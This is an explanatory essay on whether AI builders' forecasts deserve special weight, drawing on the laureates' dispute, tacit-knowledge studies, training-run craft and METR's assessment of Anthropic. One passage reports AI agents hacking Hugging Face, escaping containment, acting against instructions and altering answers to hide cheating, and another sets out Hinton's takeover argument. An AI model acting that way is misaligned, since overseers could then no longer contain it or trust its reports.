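# How much weight do AI builders' views on the future of AI deserve?

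## What is the dispute about AI builders' authority?

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on deep learning (Facebook, *Turing Award presented to Yann LeCun, Geoffrey Hinton, and Yoshua Bengio*, 2019). Deep learning is the technique behind most of today's artificial intelligence. The three now disagree sharply about whether AI could destroy humanity.

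Hinton sees a 10% to 20% risk that AI will destroy humanity over the coming decades, as Constantin (2026) reported in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. When the Channel 4 journalist Kennedy asked him in November 2026 whether AI could exterminate mankind, he saw "a significant chance of that", but added that people could still do a lot to prevent it (*‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming*, Kennedy, 2026). He reasons that this could happen without any person intending harm, as Ma (2026) reported in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*. A system pursuing a goal that people gave it may develop subgoals that help it reach that goal, and some of these could give it a reason to remove people.

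Bengio shares the worry. In an open letter to AI researchers, *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’*, Bengio (2026) describes increasingly capable systems "that we still don't know how to control" and asks staff to quit the frontier companies, the firms that train the most capable models of their time. He was still worried in late November, when CBS News (2026) published *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*.

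LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that he is not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* (박, 2026) reports the reasons he gave in Seoul on October 12, 2026. He argued that present systems are not clever enough to control humanity and that, outside mathematics and software, they mostly repeat knowledge people have already gathered. He also said that progress comes gradually and in many fields, so no superhuman machine will suddenly appear and take over. He thinks that, with proper standards, developing AI is safer than building jet aircraft. He also considers large language models, the text-trained systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, a dead end. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports that he left Meta to build "world models" at a start-up called AMI. These systems are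 meant to grasp how their surroundings behave and predict what comes next.

People who shared a prize for the same work contradict each other, so the argument has moved on to whose experience counts. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said of Hinton that "all of his predictions have been wrong" and that the 10% to 20% figure is "not grounded on science". In the interview that Constantin summarised, Hinton answered that he was pointing to a serious risk, not predicting anything specific, and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing. His comparison explains why a 10% risk would matter but not where the 10% comes from, which was one of Huang's two objections.

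Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning and professor emeritus at Berkeley, objects on different grounds. In *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview by Cerf (2026), he complained that many of the young company employees who discuss such dangers "aren't really engineers" and have never developed real products for real people. He faulted Hinton for never having created a company that offers real services. Kennedy, by contrast, wondered why anyone would not listen to a man who has devoted his life to the science of how AI works. Jordan and Kennedy disagree about Hinton because, although both assume that closeness to the technology confers authority, they differ over what counts as close.

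### How a model is made, and by whom

A builder here is anyone who professionally designs, trains or experiments on machine learning systems, in a company or a university. Builders set up a neural network, a large web of simple calculating units joined by connections of adjustable strength, and train it on examples. When the network makes a mistake, an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections (the "weights") to improve its performance. The model's abilities develop through this training, whereas a programmer writes ordinary software line by line. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, to which more than 100 independent experts contributed, divides the whole process into six stages.

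To build a model, developers and data workers first collect an immense number of examples from across the internet, remove duplicates, filter out harmful material and put the rest into a form the network can use. In pre-training, the network processes billions or trillions of these examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not tailored to a particular task. In post-training, builders prepare the model for use. They may train it further on a chosen set of examples, or apply reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. Rewards can be based on which answers people prefer or, in mathematics and programming, on whether the answer is correct. Teams typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, but pre-release tests do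 not reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the world.

The public rarely uses a model on its own. In the fourth stage, developers combine one or more models with other software. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to models such as GPT-5. Developers then release the system, either to customers or only to the company's own staff, monitor how it performs and update it. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so few organisations can do it. Outsiders know little about how developers made most of the advanced models.

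Several overlapping groups do this work. Capability researchers try to make models more able by experimenting with training methods, data and network designs. Safety researchers study whether a model will do what its developers intend, test it for dangerous abilities and build safeguards. Engineers write the software that spreads one model over thousands of chips, keep long training runs going and turn the result into a product. Academics invent methods and study how networks learn, usually with far less computing power than a company has, and teach many of the people who take the other jobs. An engineer may know why a training run failed but have no considered view on whether a future model would deceive its makers, while a safety researcher may have studied that question but be unable to explain the failed run.

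The laureates have moved between these groups. When the award was announced in 2019, LeCun was Facebook's chief AI scientist, Hinton held posts at Google and the University of Toronto, and Bengio worked at the University of Montreal. LeCun is now at AMI, and in 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that aims to build safe AI. None of the three works at a frontier company today, and their standing comes from their foundational work. Jacob Coxon, a young researcher, resigned from the frontier company Anthropic in September 2026 with a public warning. His standing came from having worked inside such a company, which Jordan mocked as "I'm on the inside, and I can see it."

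### Three kinds of claim

An AI builder may make claims about current systems, the next year or two, or decades ahead and the possibility of catastrophe. Interviews often mix these kinds of claims, even though the evidence for them is very different.

LeCun and Bengio disagree even about how present AI agents have behaved. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI models equipped to carry out tasks on their own, hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. LeCun told Forlini that the agents did "exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the fault lay in badly designed sandboxes, the closed computing environments meant to contain them. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio said of the incidents of recent months that agents had acted "against instructions", escaped containment and altered their answers to hide cheating. Part of the conflict may be verbal,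 since an agent can pursue its assigned task and still break a rule about how to do it. The rest can be checked against the agents' instructions, access settings and logs, which a person who has built such agents is well placed to read.

Claims about the next year or two are harder. Booth (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton*, reports that Hinton warned in November 2026 that AI could set off a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Knowing what models can already do and what companies are training clearly helps with a forecast like this. But a blackout also depends on how well banks and grid operators defend their networks, which AI researchers do not learn from training models. And because Hinton said only that an incident "could" happen, the absence of one by the end of 2027 would not prove him wrong. Only a series of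 such forecasts, with dates and probabilities, would show how good a forecaster he is.

Nobody has such a record for predicting catastrophe. The systems in question do not exist yet, and the decades covered by Hinton's 10% to 20% estimate have not passed, so Huang cannot count it as a failed prediction. LeCun's confidence is equally untested. Hinton also says of a takeover that "you don't get a second chance". If he is right, experience could correct a false reassurance only when it was too late.

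Reaching a conclusion about catastrophe therefore takes premises beyond how today's models work. Hinton's argument depends on future systems outstripping people, forming harmful subgoals and acting on them before anyone can stop them. LeCun's depends on progress staying gradual and developers keeping to decent safety standards. LeCun's knowledge of neural networks clearly helps in judging whether large language models are a dead end, but whether competing companies will keep to safety standards is a question about companies and governments. Even the best authority alive on how networks learn can know no more about that than an ordinary citizen, and if the premise is false, the conclusion no longer follows. The laureates' disagreement and the widely scattered answers in surveys of AI researchers also show that deep knowledge of today's systems is compatible with opposite views of the long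 run.

### What "special weight" means

If a builder's opinion deserves weight, hearing it should change a listener's mind. The likelihood ratio measures by how much. It is the probability that the builder would make a statement if it were true, divided by the probability that the builder would make it if it were false. The listener multiplies the odds held beforehand by this ratio:

odds after hearing the statement = odds before × likelihood ratio

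Suppose a listener thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that AI agents will be able to do a certain job by the end of next year. A builder says they will. If builders like this one say "yes" in 80% of the cases where the answer is yes and in 20% of the cases where it is no, the ratio is 80/20, or 4. Multiplying the odds by this ratio gives 4 to 4, a probability of 50%. If the speaker is instead a well-read outsider who says "yes" in 60% of the yes cases and 40% of the no cases, the ratio is 1.5, and the listener's estimate should rise only to about 27%. A builder's view has special weight on a question when its ratio is further from 1 than the ratio for an informed person who does not build AI.

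The ratio depends on more than the speaker's knowledge. A speaker who would say the same thing whether or not it was true has a ratio of 1, and the listener should not change their belief, however expert the speaker is. Jordan's criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic amounts to saying that they are such speakers. He told Cerf that the companies talk of danger to attract attention and to shield themselves from criticism once they are publicly traded. If he is right, they would talk that way even if AI were safe. Reassurance can fail the same test. Bengio admits that for a long time he minimised his colleagues' warnings out of "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe to continue the work he loved. His calm in those years was poor evidence of safety, even though he was already among the most eminent people in the field.

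Disagreement among builders also reduces the weight their views deserve. If a second builder, exactly as reliable as the first, says the agents will not manage the job, the ratio for that answer is 20/80, and the odds fall back to 1 to 4. A listener who considers Hinton and LeCun equally reliable on catastrophe, and hears only their conclusions, ends up roughly where they began. Adding Bengio's view moves the listener towards worry, but if he and Hinton have persuaded each other or drawn on the same arguments, the shift is smaller than an independent opinion would produce.

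In principle, somebody could work out the ratio for the job forecast by counting past cases. Catastrophe has no past cases, so any ratio for it has to be estimated from what builders know, how they have done on nearer questions and what they stand to gain.

### The two positions

People who would defer to builders argue that builders have evidence nobody else has. Builders work with systems before release, see experiments that their companies never publish, and develop a sense of what training can achieve that they cannot fully put into words. Even Bengio, who urges staff at the frontier companies to resign, grants that they have "vastly more information and resources than the public".

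Those who oppose deferring to AI builders argue that building today's systems is poor training for judging future ones. The work teaches people to get results from existing models, while the long-run questions depend on machines nobody has built and on how whole societies respond to them. These critics compare relying on AI developers for such forecasts to relying on energy companies for climate forecasts. Builders have also chosen this career, and many have money and reputation at stake.

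## What do people learn by building AI systems that they cannot learn by reading?

The feel for training that builders gain through practice, and cannot fully explain, is a form of tacit knowledge. The idea comes from Michael Polanyi, a physical chemist turned philosopher, whose 1966 book *The Tacit Dimension* started from the fact that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd but could not write instructions that would let a stranger do it. Polanyi thought that science depends on such knowledge, including practices that scientists inherit and, as *Michael Polanyi and tacit knowledge* explains, the hunches and informed guesses that guide exploration. If he was right, a scientist's hunch can be worth something even when the scientist cannot defend it, though a worthless hunch may sound exactly the same to a listener.

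### The laser that nobody could build from the instructions

The sociologist Harry Collins found a case that showed the difference between learning by building and learning by reading. In *The TEA Set*, Collins (1974) followed physicists who were trying to copy the TEA laser, a new gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory had announced early in 1970. The laser was fairly cheap, and anyone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days. In the summer of 1971, Collins located seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, and interviewed their staff. He later interviewed the North American scientists who had passed the technique on.

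Nobody Collins spoke to had built the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one with a working laser, or exchanged staff with it. Collins also heard of two failed attempts to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never built the device.

Physics Today's *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge* gives an example of what the documents on building a laser left out. A physicist who had seen a working laser would build a metal frame to hold a heavy capacitor close to the top electrode. A physicist with only the circuit diagram would naturally put the capacitor on the bench, and the laser would not work because the wire between the capacitor and the electrode would be too long.

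Secrecy caused some of the difficulty. The laboratories competed, and one scientist admitted to telling "the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth". But the builders often did not know which details mattered. One laboratory received equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that the machining had to be very precise, and could not make the electrodes. Another British team filed theirs roughly to shape from templates, an American team used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. One developer had four theories of how the laser operated, all contradicting each other.

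In *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (2001), Collins described a slower case, in which Western laboratories took about 20 years to repeat a Russian measurement of sapphire. He attributed at least part of the delay to tacit knowledge that had not reached them. He conceded that the laser case suited his argument unusually well because the field was new and experimental. Training large AI models is also new and experimental.

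### Which expertise would a forecast for 2040 use?

In *The Third Wave of Science Studies*, Collins and his colleague Robert Evans went on to distinguish contributory expertise, the ability to do a field's work, from what they later called interactional expertise, the ability to discuss that work competently. Reading gives a person neither kind of expertise. In their scheme, according to the notes *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), someone who has only read a field's papers has "primary source knowledge" and may not know which papers people in the field consider important.

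Interactional expertise comes from spending time with specialists. Collins, the standard example, studied gravitational-wave physicists for so long that, according to a review in American Scientist, he can pass for an expert when discussing their subject, though he cannot do the experiments or the mathematics. A forecaster or civil servant who spent years among AI researchers could presumably do the same. So people who never train a model can still learn part of what builders know and papers leave out.

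Collins and Evans later added referred expertise, which is experience from one field applied to another. Someone who has managed the construction of a telescope relies on it when they take over a particle accelerator.

Suppose a builder predicts that AI will do nearly all office work by 2040. The builder's contributory expertise covers the training methods of 2026. The prediction falls within that expertise if companies still use those methods in 2040 with more computing power, but if they use methods that nobody has invented yet, the builder is applying experience from one field to another. The prediction also depends on the supply of chips, the law and how quickly employers change their habits. The builder has interactional expertise in these subjects at best, and many builders will not have even that.

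The forecast therefore draws on real expertise only to the extent that the systems of 2040 resemble today's, and people disagree about how closely they will. If LeCun is right that large language models are a dead end, much of the hands-on experience of today's builders will be with a different kind of system from the one they are forecasting.

The laser study gives a little evidence on how well experience carries over to a new device. Laboratories that already had relevant skills needed fewer visits, but they still needed contact with someone who had built the device. Experience also carried over between designs of the same laser. A physicist at the Canadian laboratory could see that another team's success depended on an electrical property of its transformer, which people then thought insignificant. The physicist credited this insight to previous experience.

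### What a training run teaches

Ordinary software often stops with an error message when a programmer makes a mistake, but a neural network usually keeps running. In *A Recipe for Training Neural Networks* (2019), Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who was then running AI at Tesla, wrote that most of the time a faulty network will "train but silently work a bit worse". For example, a programmer may mirror the training images but forget to mirror their labels, and the network can still perform fairly well because it learns to detect the mirrored images and adjust its predictions. Another mistake lets a model see what it is supposed to predict.

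His remedy was to work out what should happen at each step and then check. An untrained network that sorts images into ten categories should give each category a probability of about 1/10. Its error on the usual measure should therefore start at −ln(1/10), or about 2.3, and a different value points to a mistake. Next, the builder trains the network on as few as two examples, which it should be able to memorise perfectly. The builder also trains a version with every input set to zero. If that version does as well as the one given real inputs, the network is learning nothing from its inputs.

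Anyone can learn these rules by reading them, but other parts of the recipe are harder to pass on. Karpathy recommended watching a network's predictions change during training, because you can often "feel the network 'struggle'". He also found that networks keep improving for an "unintuitively long time". He once accidentally left a model training over the winter break, and when he came back it was the best of its kind.

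Meta's training of OPT-175B, a language model it built in late 2021 to match OpenAI's GPT-3, shows the craft on a larger scale. *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022) describes two months of work on 992 chips. Hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts and, by the paper's estimate, more than 70 automatic ones. The engineering notes *OPT-175B* estimate that the machines did useful training only 52% to 59% of the time.

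Several times the learning itself also went wrong, and the model's error shot up when it should have been falling. The team noticed that, at the same time, a scaling factor that protects very small numbers from rounding to zero tended to collapse and activity in the network's last layer tended to spike. They learned to go back to a saved copy of the model from which both measurements had behaved well, reduce the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the weights) and carry on. Some of their other ideas failed. For example, they switched to a simpler training algorithm in the middle of the run, but progress stalled and they switched back.

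Meta published the OPT-175B team's 114-page logbook, which Meta AI's *OPT-175B large language model applications* presents as a behind-the-scenes resource for newcomers. The course chapter *Infrastructure and platforms for training* uses it to describe engineers who spent much of the day watching curves, knowing that idle machines cost $2,500 an hour. A bug in the code that splits the model across chips wasted some early runs.

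Three years after Meta published the log, a team at Hugging Face lost a much longer run to a bug in the same kind of code. Hugging Face describes in *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) how it trained SmolLM3, a small language model, on 11 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. After the first trillion, the model was doing worse than the team expected. According to *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025), this was because the chips sharing the work had all received the same random seed, the number used to generate their random starting values, when each needed its own. Nothing had crashed, and according to *What training a world-class LLM looks like*, the team caught the problem only by comparing the model with a smaller, older one. They had to start the run again.

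Hugging Face calls training models "a learning-by-doing discipline" and expects a team that trains a model every quarter to improve much faster than one that trains a model every year. Reasoning in advance is a poor substitute for this practice. For instance, training on scientific papers can make small models worse, probably because the style of the papers is so narrow, even though they seem like ideal training material. Published reports leave out much of what builders learn this way, since they mostly describe what worked.

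Researchers call the judgment that comes from such experience "taste". Neel Nanda, who has led a research team at Google DeepMind, describes it in *My Research Process* as the intuitions that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions, such as which experiment will give a convincing result. He compares acquiring taste to training a network, since it starts out bad and needs a lot of varied, high-quality experience. At Anthropic, taste may now be the main thing people contribute. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* summarises a 2026 article by the Anthropic Institute, which found that the company's model Claude could already match or beat people at writing code and running experiments. Researchers were still clearly better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and knowing when to give up on an idea.

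### Does the craft help with forecasting?

Much of the argument about AI's future is about how to interpret failures. When a model does badly, either the method has reached a limit or somebody has made a mistake, and the scores alone may not show which. Forecasters who take mistakes for limits will expect progress to come later than it does. An observer who saw only SmolLM3's disappointing results might have concluded that a model of that size could do no better, but the people training it found the faulty seeds. The rising error in Meta's run could have looked like a sign that such large models were inherently unstable, until a lower learning rate got the training going again. Similarly, the inventors of the first TEA laser went ahead although others had assured them, in writing and in person, that the principle could not work.

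Builders also learn that high scores can mislead. Those who have seen test answers leak into training data know to check for this before treating a high score as progress. When OPT-175B did about as well on a test of conversation as a system trained specifically for that kind of task, Zhang and colleagues were surprised and suspected that the test had leaked into the training data. They searched the data for the first conversation in the test and did not find it. Then they tried the model on a part of the test that had never been released. Its perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, was 10.7, against 10.8 on the public part, so leakage did not seem to explain the score.

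Experience building AI systems is a good reason to listen to builders about whether a particular obstacle will soon be overcome, or whether an impressive result will hold up outside a demonstration. Any forecast of AI's future has to begin with judgments like these, and few other people are equipped to make them.

One argument against relying on builders' craft for longer forecasts is that it consists of details, such as random seeds, learning rates and scaling factors, that belong to one way of making AI. Even within that method, the settings that suited small versions of OPT were not necessarily right for the large one, and Hugging Face found that promising small experiments sometimes failed at scale. Software has also replaced some of the skill. When Meta trained a later model, Llama 3, on about 16,000 chips, it had 419 failures in 54 days, and automated systems handled 99% of the recoveries.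 Argonne National Laboratory's *Pretraining LLMs* (2026) now includes automatic restarts in its practical lessons for newcomers. Knowledge of a method can therefore lose value while the method is still in use.

In his recipe, Karpathy warned readers not to "get over-excited about unsupervised pretraining", which means training a network first on unlabelled data. He knew of no strong results from it in modern computer vision, though he noted in passing that it seemed to be working for language. Pretraining on text later became the basis of ChatGPT and its rivals. Karpathy was advising people who wanted a working network, not predicting the future of AI, and his advice was reasonable for someone building an image classifier in 2019. But it would have been a poor guide to where the field was going.

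Nanda's comparison with a network points to a deeper problem, because a network is most reliable on examples that resemble its training data. Builders have watched many experiments succeed or fail, but they have had no feedback on the AI systems of 2040. *Research is exploration* similarly argues that taste comes from particular experiments, generalises only partly and loses value as the field moves away from them. The laser physicists could prove their skill by switching on the laser, but builders have no way yet to test a forecast for 2040.

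Eminent researchers may lack broad competence even within AI. Jason Wei, who has worked at Google and OpenAI, argues in *AI research is a max-performance domain* that a researcher can be world-class by being very good at one part of the job. He knows a top AI researcher who "probably wouldn't pass a basic coding interview". So a famous result does not show that its author has the debugging skill described here, let alone a good sense of where the whole field is heading.

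The argument that builders gain better judgment from hands-on work is convincing for the next obstacle but gets weaker with each one after it. Suppose a forecast depends on judging whether each of five successive problems will be solved, and a builder gets each judgment right 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the builder will get all five right only about 33% of the time (0.8⁵). Even that is generous, because it assumes that the builder can judge the fifth problem as well as the current one, though the fifth may involve a method that does not exist yet.

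## What do people inside the leading AI companies see that others do not?

A lawyer at a frontier AI company who has read an unreleased model's test scores may have no idea how to train a network, but knows something that Hinton, Bengio and LeCun do not, since none of the three works at such a company now. Builders inside the companies often have both technical skill and private evidence. The two should be considered separately, because a company could share its test scores with outsiders in minutes, while technical skill takes years to teach.

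Staff can use new models before the public does. They may also know which training runs failed, how much of the company's research AI now does, and what the company plans to train next. All of this is relevant to forecasts. For example, staff can learn from a failed run that an approach outsiders are still counting on does not work.

### Two claims from 2024

Leopold Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI researcher, made the boldest claim for insiders. In his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that "perhaps a few hundred people", most of them in San Francisco and the AI companies, understood what was about to happen, and he counted himself among them. He complained that pundits still dismissed the models as merely predicting the next word. According to Fortune (2025), he wanted governments and investors to recognise how soon AGI (AI that matches or beats skilled humans across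 most mental work) might arrive.

Yet he described his material as public information, his own ideas, general knowledge of the field and San Francisco gossip, and his central argument extends published trends in computing power and algorithms. (His forecast that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027 has not yet been settled.) If he was right about the few hundred, their main advantage was that they took public trends seriously, which anyone could have done.

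In the same month, 13 current and former employees of frontier AI companies, 11 of them from OpenAI, wrote in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that AI companies hold "substantial non-public information" about what their systems can do, how well their safeguards work and how likely various harms are. They said the companies had only weak obligations to share some of this information with governments, and none to share it with civil society. They asked for safe ways to raise concerns with company boards, regulators and the public. They did not disclose the information, so readers learned that people who had seen it were worried, but could not tell whether it justified the worry.

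### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR, an outside non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, saw some of this evidence in 2026. It had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR interviewed about fifteen employees and took no payment, though it used Anthropic's models for free. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the blogger Mowshowitz quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes measurements from training, benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Anthropic could decline individual requests, and Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) points out that METR did not try the unreleased models itself.

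METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The estimate covers only well-specified tasks, whose results are easy to grade. Not everyone on the team agreed with it, and METR would not have been surprised by a figure as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

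Part of the evidence is a score that combines many benchmarks. It had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power had not caused the acceleration, and guessed that AI's help with research accounted for about 80% of it.

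Readers cannot check most of the reasoning because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and an analysis of possible bottlenecks.

The public therefore has a verdict and must decide how far to trust METR. The verdict deserves more weight than the same words from Anthropic would, because METR is funded by donations and had less to gain from either answer. But METR is not entirely independent. One team member had received and declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

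*Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) also reports METR's conclusion that Anthropic's public report of August understated, overall, how much AI was speeding up the company's research. In that report, Anthropic called the speedup considerable but put it at less than double. The private version, according to Brinsa, gave a central estimate just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, but added that the true figure could plausibly exceed 2. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. Anyone who deferred to Anthropic's public statements would therefore have accepted a milder view than its staff held. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) nevertheless agrees with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low.

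Companies can also misread their own data. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report in which Anthropic used a staff survey to help argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because the sample was small, and that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". METR still accepted Anthropic's conclusion, based on other evidence.

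Outsiders disagreed about how much the November assessment added to what they already knew. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, called it the most important update on AI risk in the last couple of years. She works at METR but had seen only the public version. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Mowshowitz barely changed his mind because, he wrote, he had already believed the people with inside information who were warning loudly that progress was fast and time short. He conceded that someone looking only at released models could have argued that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. The scores of internal models ruled that out. In this case, listening to insiders worked better than extrapolating from public releases.

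Cotra's calculation shows how much an outsider can do with a single disclosed number. AI capabilities grow through more computing power and through better methods. If overall progress has doubled while computing power grows at its old rate, methods must be improving more than twice as fast, and she assumed two to three times. She then supposed that the discovery of new methods depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments:

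rate of discovery ∝ √labour × √computing power

Cotra assumes that labour and computing power matter equally in discovering new methods. On that assumption, with computing power unchanged, discovering methods two to three times as fast takes 4 to 9 (2² to 3²) times as much labour. She raised her guess to about 10 because ideas get harder to find. That is close to the result of informal polls in which Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them about 12 times faster at their own work, but METR considered the polls very loose evidence. The redacted analysis of bottlenecks might have helped to test Cotra's assumption.

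### How much is a head start worth?

Suppose a capability doubles every *d* months and insiders see each new model *L* months before the public. Then

extra doublings seen by insiders = L / d

A common measure of capability is the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, at which a model should succeed half the time. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. If we assume that insiders see models four months before the public does, they are one doubling ahead, so when the best public model can manage 16-hour tasks, they would already have seen one that can manage 32-hour tasks.

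Insiders with a four-month lead have already seen a third (4/12) of the doublings that a one-year forecast has to cover, but less than 2% (4/240) of those in a twenty-year forecast. The share is the lead divided by the length of the forecast, whatever the doubling time.

Uncertainty about the trend itself has the opposite pattern. In January METR (2026) put the doubling time at 196.5 days, or about six and a half months, using its full set of models. A forecaster who does not know which rate will hold faces a gap that keeps widening:

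| Forecast for | Doublings if one takes 4 months | Doublings if one takes 196.5 days | Gap | Insiders' head start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year ahead | 3 | 1.9 | 1.1 | 1 |
| 3 years ahead | 9 | 5.6 | 3.4 | 1 |
| 20 years ahead | 60 | 37 | 23 | 1 |

For a forecast of next year, seeing the unreleased model helps about as much as knowing which of the two trends is right. Over twenty years, knowing the right trend helps 23 times as much as seeing the model, though neither trend is likely to last that long.

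One forecast from early 2026 shows insiders' short-range advantage. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast Cotra made on January 14, when her median estimate for the longest AI time horizon at the end of the year was 24 hours. The best measured model was then at about five hours. Within weeks, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, and by early March Cotra considered her forecast much too conservative. METR's estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, but anyone at Anthropic who was testing Opus 4.6 in mid-January had good reason to guess higher than she did.

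Outsiders can estimate part of what insiders see. If they know that companies usually hold models for four months before releasing them, they can extend the public trend by one doubling. But only insiders know whether the unreleased model kept to the trend.

Knowledge of a new method is the exception, because it can change the doubling time, *d*. If a company finds a way to cut *d* from four months to two, and the change lasts, its staff should expect 30 doublings over the next five years while outsiders expect 15. OpenAI's researchers may have had such knowledge before September 2024, when the company released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering.

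Anthropic's unreleased models mattered to METR for a similar reason. According to Brinsa, they strengthened the case that progress had permanently sped up rather than jumped once. A single jump raises the forecast for every later year by the same amount, whereas a faster trend raises it more each year. But staff who know about a new method may not know how long it will keep producing gains, and their advantage ends when competitors discover it or the company publishes it.

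### The insiders' change of tune

In December 2024 the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan, Benedikt Ströbl and Sayash Kapoor argued in their essay *Is AI progress slowing down?* that industry insiders deserve little deference. The essay followed news reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had all run into trouble with their next models. Until then, the prevailing view in the industry had been that ever larger models would keep bringing progress, but many insiders suddenly began to say otherwise. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and perhaps the best-known champion of scaling, said that the gains from scaling up pre-training had levelled off. People in the industry now hoped to make progress by letting models compute for longer before they answer.

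Narayanan and his co-authors thought it was too early to conclude that the old approach had stopped working. They objected that people with real foresight would not have reversed themselves so abruptly. Because several companies were close to the frontier and some released their models openly, they estimated that insiders were at most a few months ahead, a minor advantage in a three-year forecast. The table supports calling the advantage minor, since a four-month lead covers only one of the nine doublings. They added that whistleblowers had relied mostly on the same speculation as everyone else, that business and social factors shape AI's course at least as much as technical ones, and that insiders have commercial reasons to say what they say.

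AI has advanced quickly since then. METR put the time horizon of GPT-5, released in August 2025, at 2 hours and 17 minutes, and that of Opus 4.6, half a year later, at about 12 hours. By May 2026 its tests could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (November 2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported further fast progress in public models. The models did worse on tasks where success is hard to check. According to Newsroom America, when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. Kapoor said this weakness on open-ended tasks did not surprise him.

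The essay did not predict a slowdown, so fast progress does not refute it. The insiders who turned to reasoning models also chose well, whatever their motives. METR's assessment poses more of a problem for the essay's claim that people overestimate how much companies know in private. Less than two years after the essay, Anthropic's private data showed a change of pace that was hard to see from outside.

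Internal data can also suggest that AI is less capable than benchmarks imply. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolations from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google released on how AI performs in their own work. The extrapolated length of task that AI could complete at an 80% success rate was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Some gap is unsurprising, because METR's test problems are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, unlike most office work. Employees who watch agents struggle with ordinary work see evidence against the boldest forecasts that is missing from benchmark charts.

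### The certainty trough

People who produce such figures may trust them less than the people who repeat them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie described this pattern in *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), his history of nuclear missile guidance. The engineers closest to the work knew how much judgment went into an accuracy figure and had doubts about it. People who were committed to the missile programme but only used the figures were more confident. People who opposed the programme or favoured a rival technology, such as the manned bomber, were the least certain. Uncertainty was therefore lowest at a middle distance from the work, and MacKenzie called this dip the "certainty trough".

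In AI, the researchers who train and test models would be the producers, and executives, investors and keen customers would be in the trough, where uncertainty is lowest. METR's findings at Anthropic fit this pattern. The company's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up came from AI, and METR wrote that researchers on both sides were significantly uncertain about how to combine the evidence.

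MacKenzie's curve is a sketch based on one technology, and it does not always hold. The anthropologist Myanna Lahsen, who studied climate modellers, reported in 2005 that some of them were less alert to their models' weaknesses than certain scientists who had not built the models. Aschenbrenner had worked at OpenAI and was very confident. Still, a civil servant who hears an executive quote a twofold speed-up would be wise to ask the people who measured it what range they would accept. METR's range for the speed-up at Anthropic was 1.3 to 3.

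## How well do builders predict the results of experiments?

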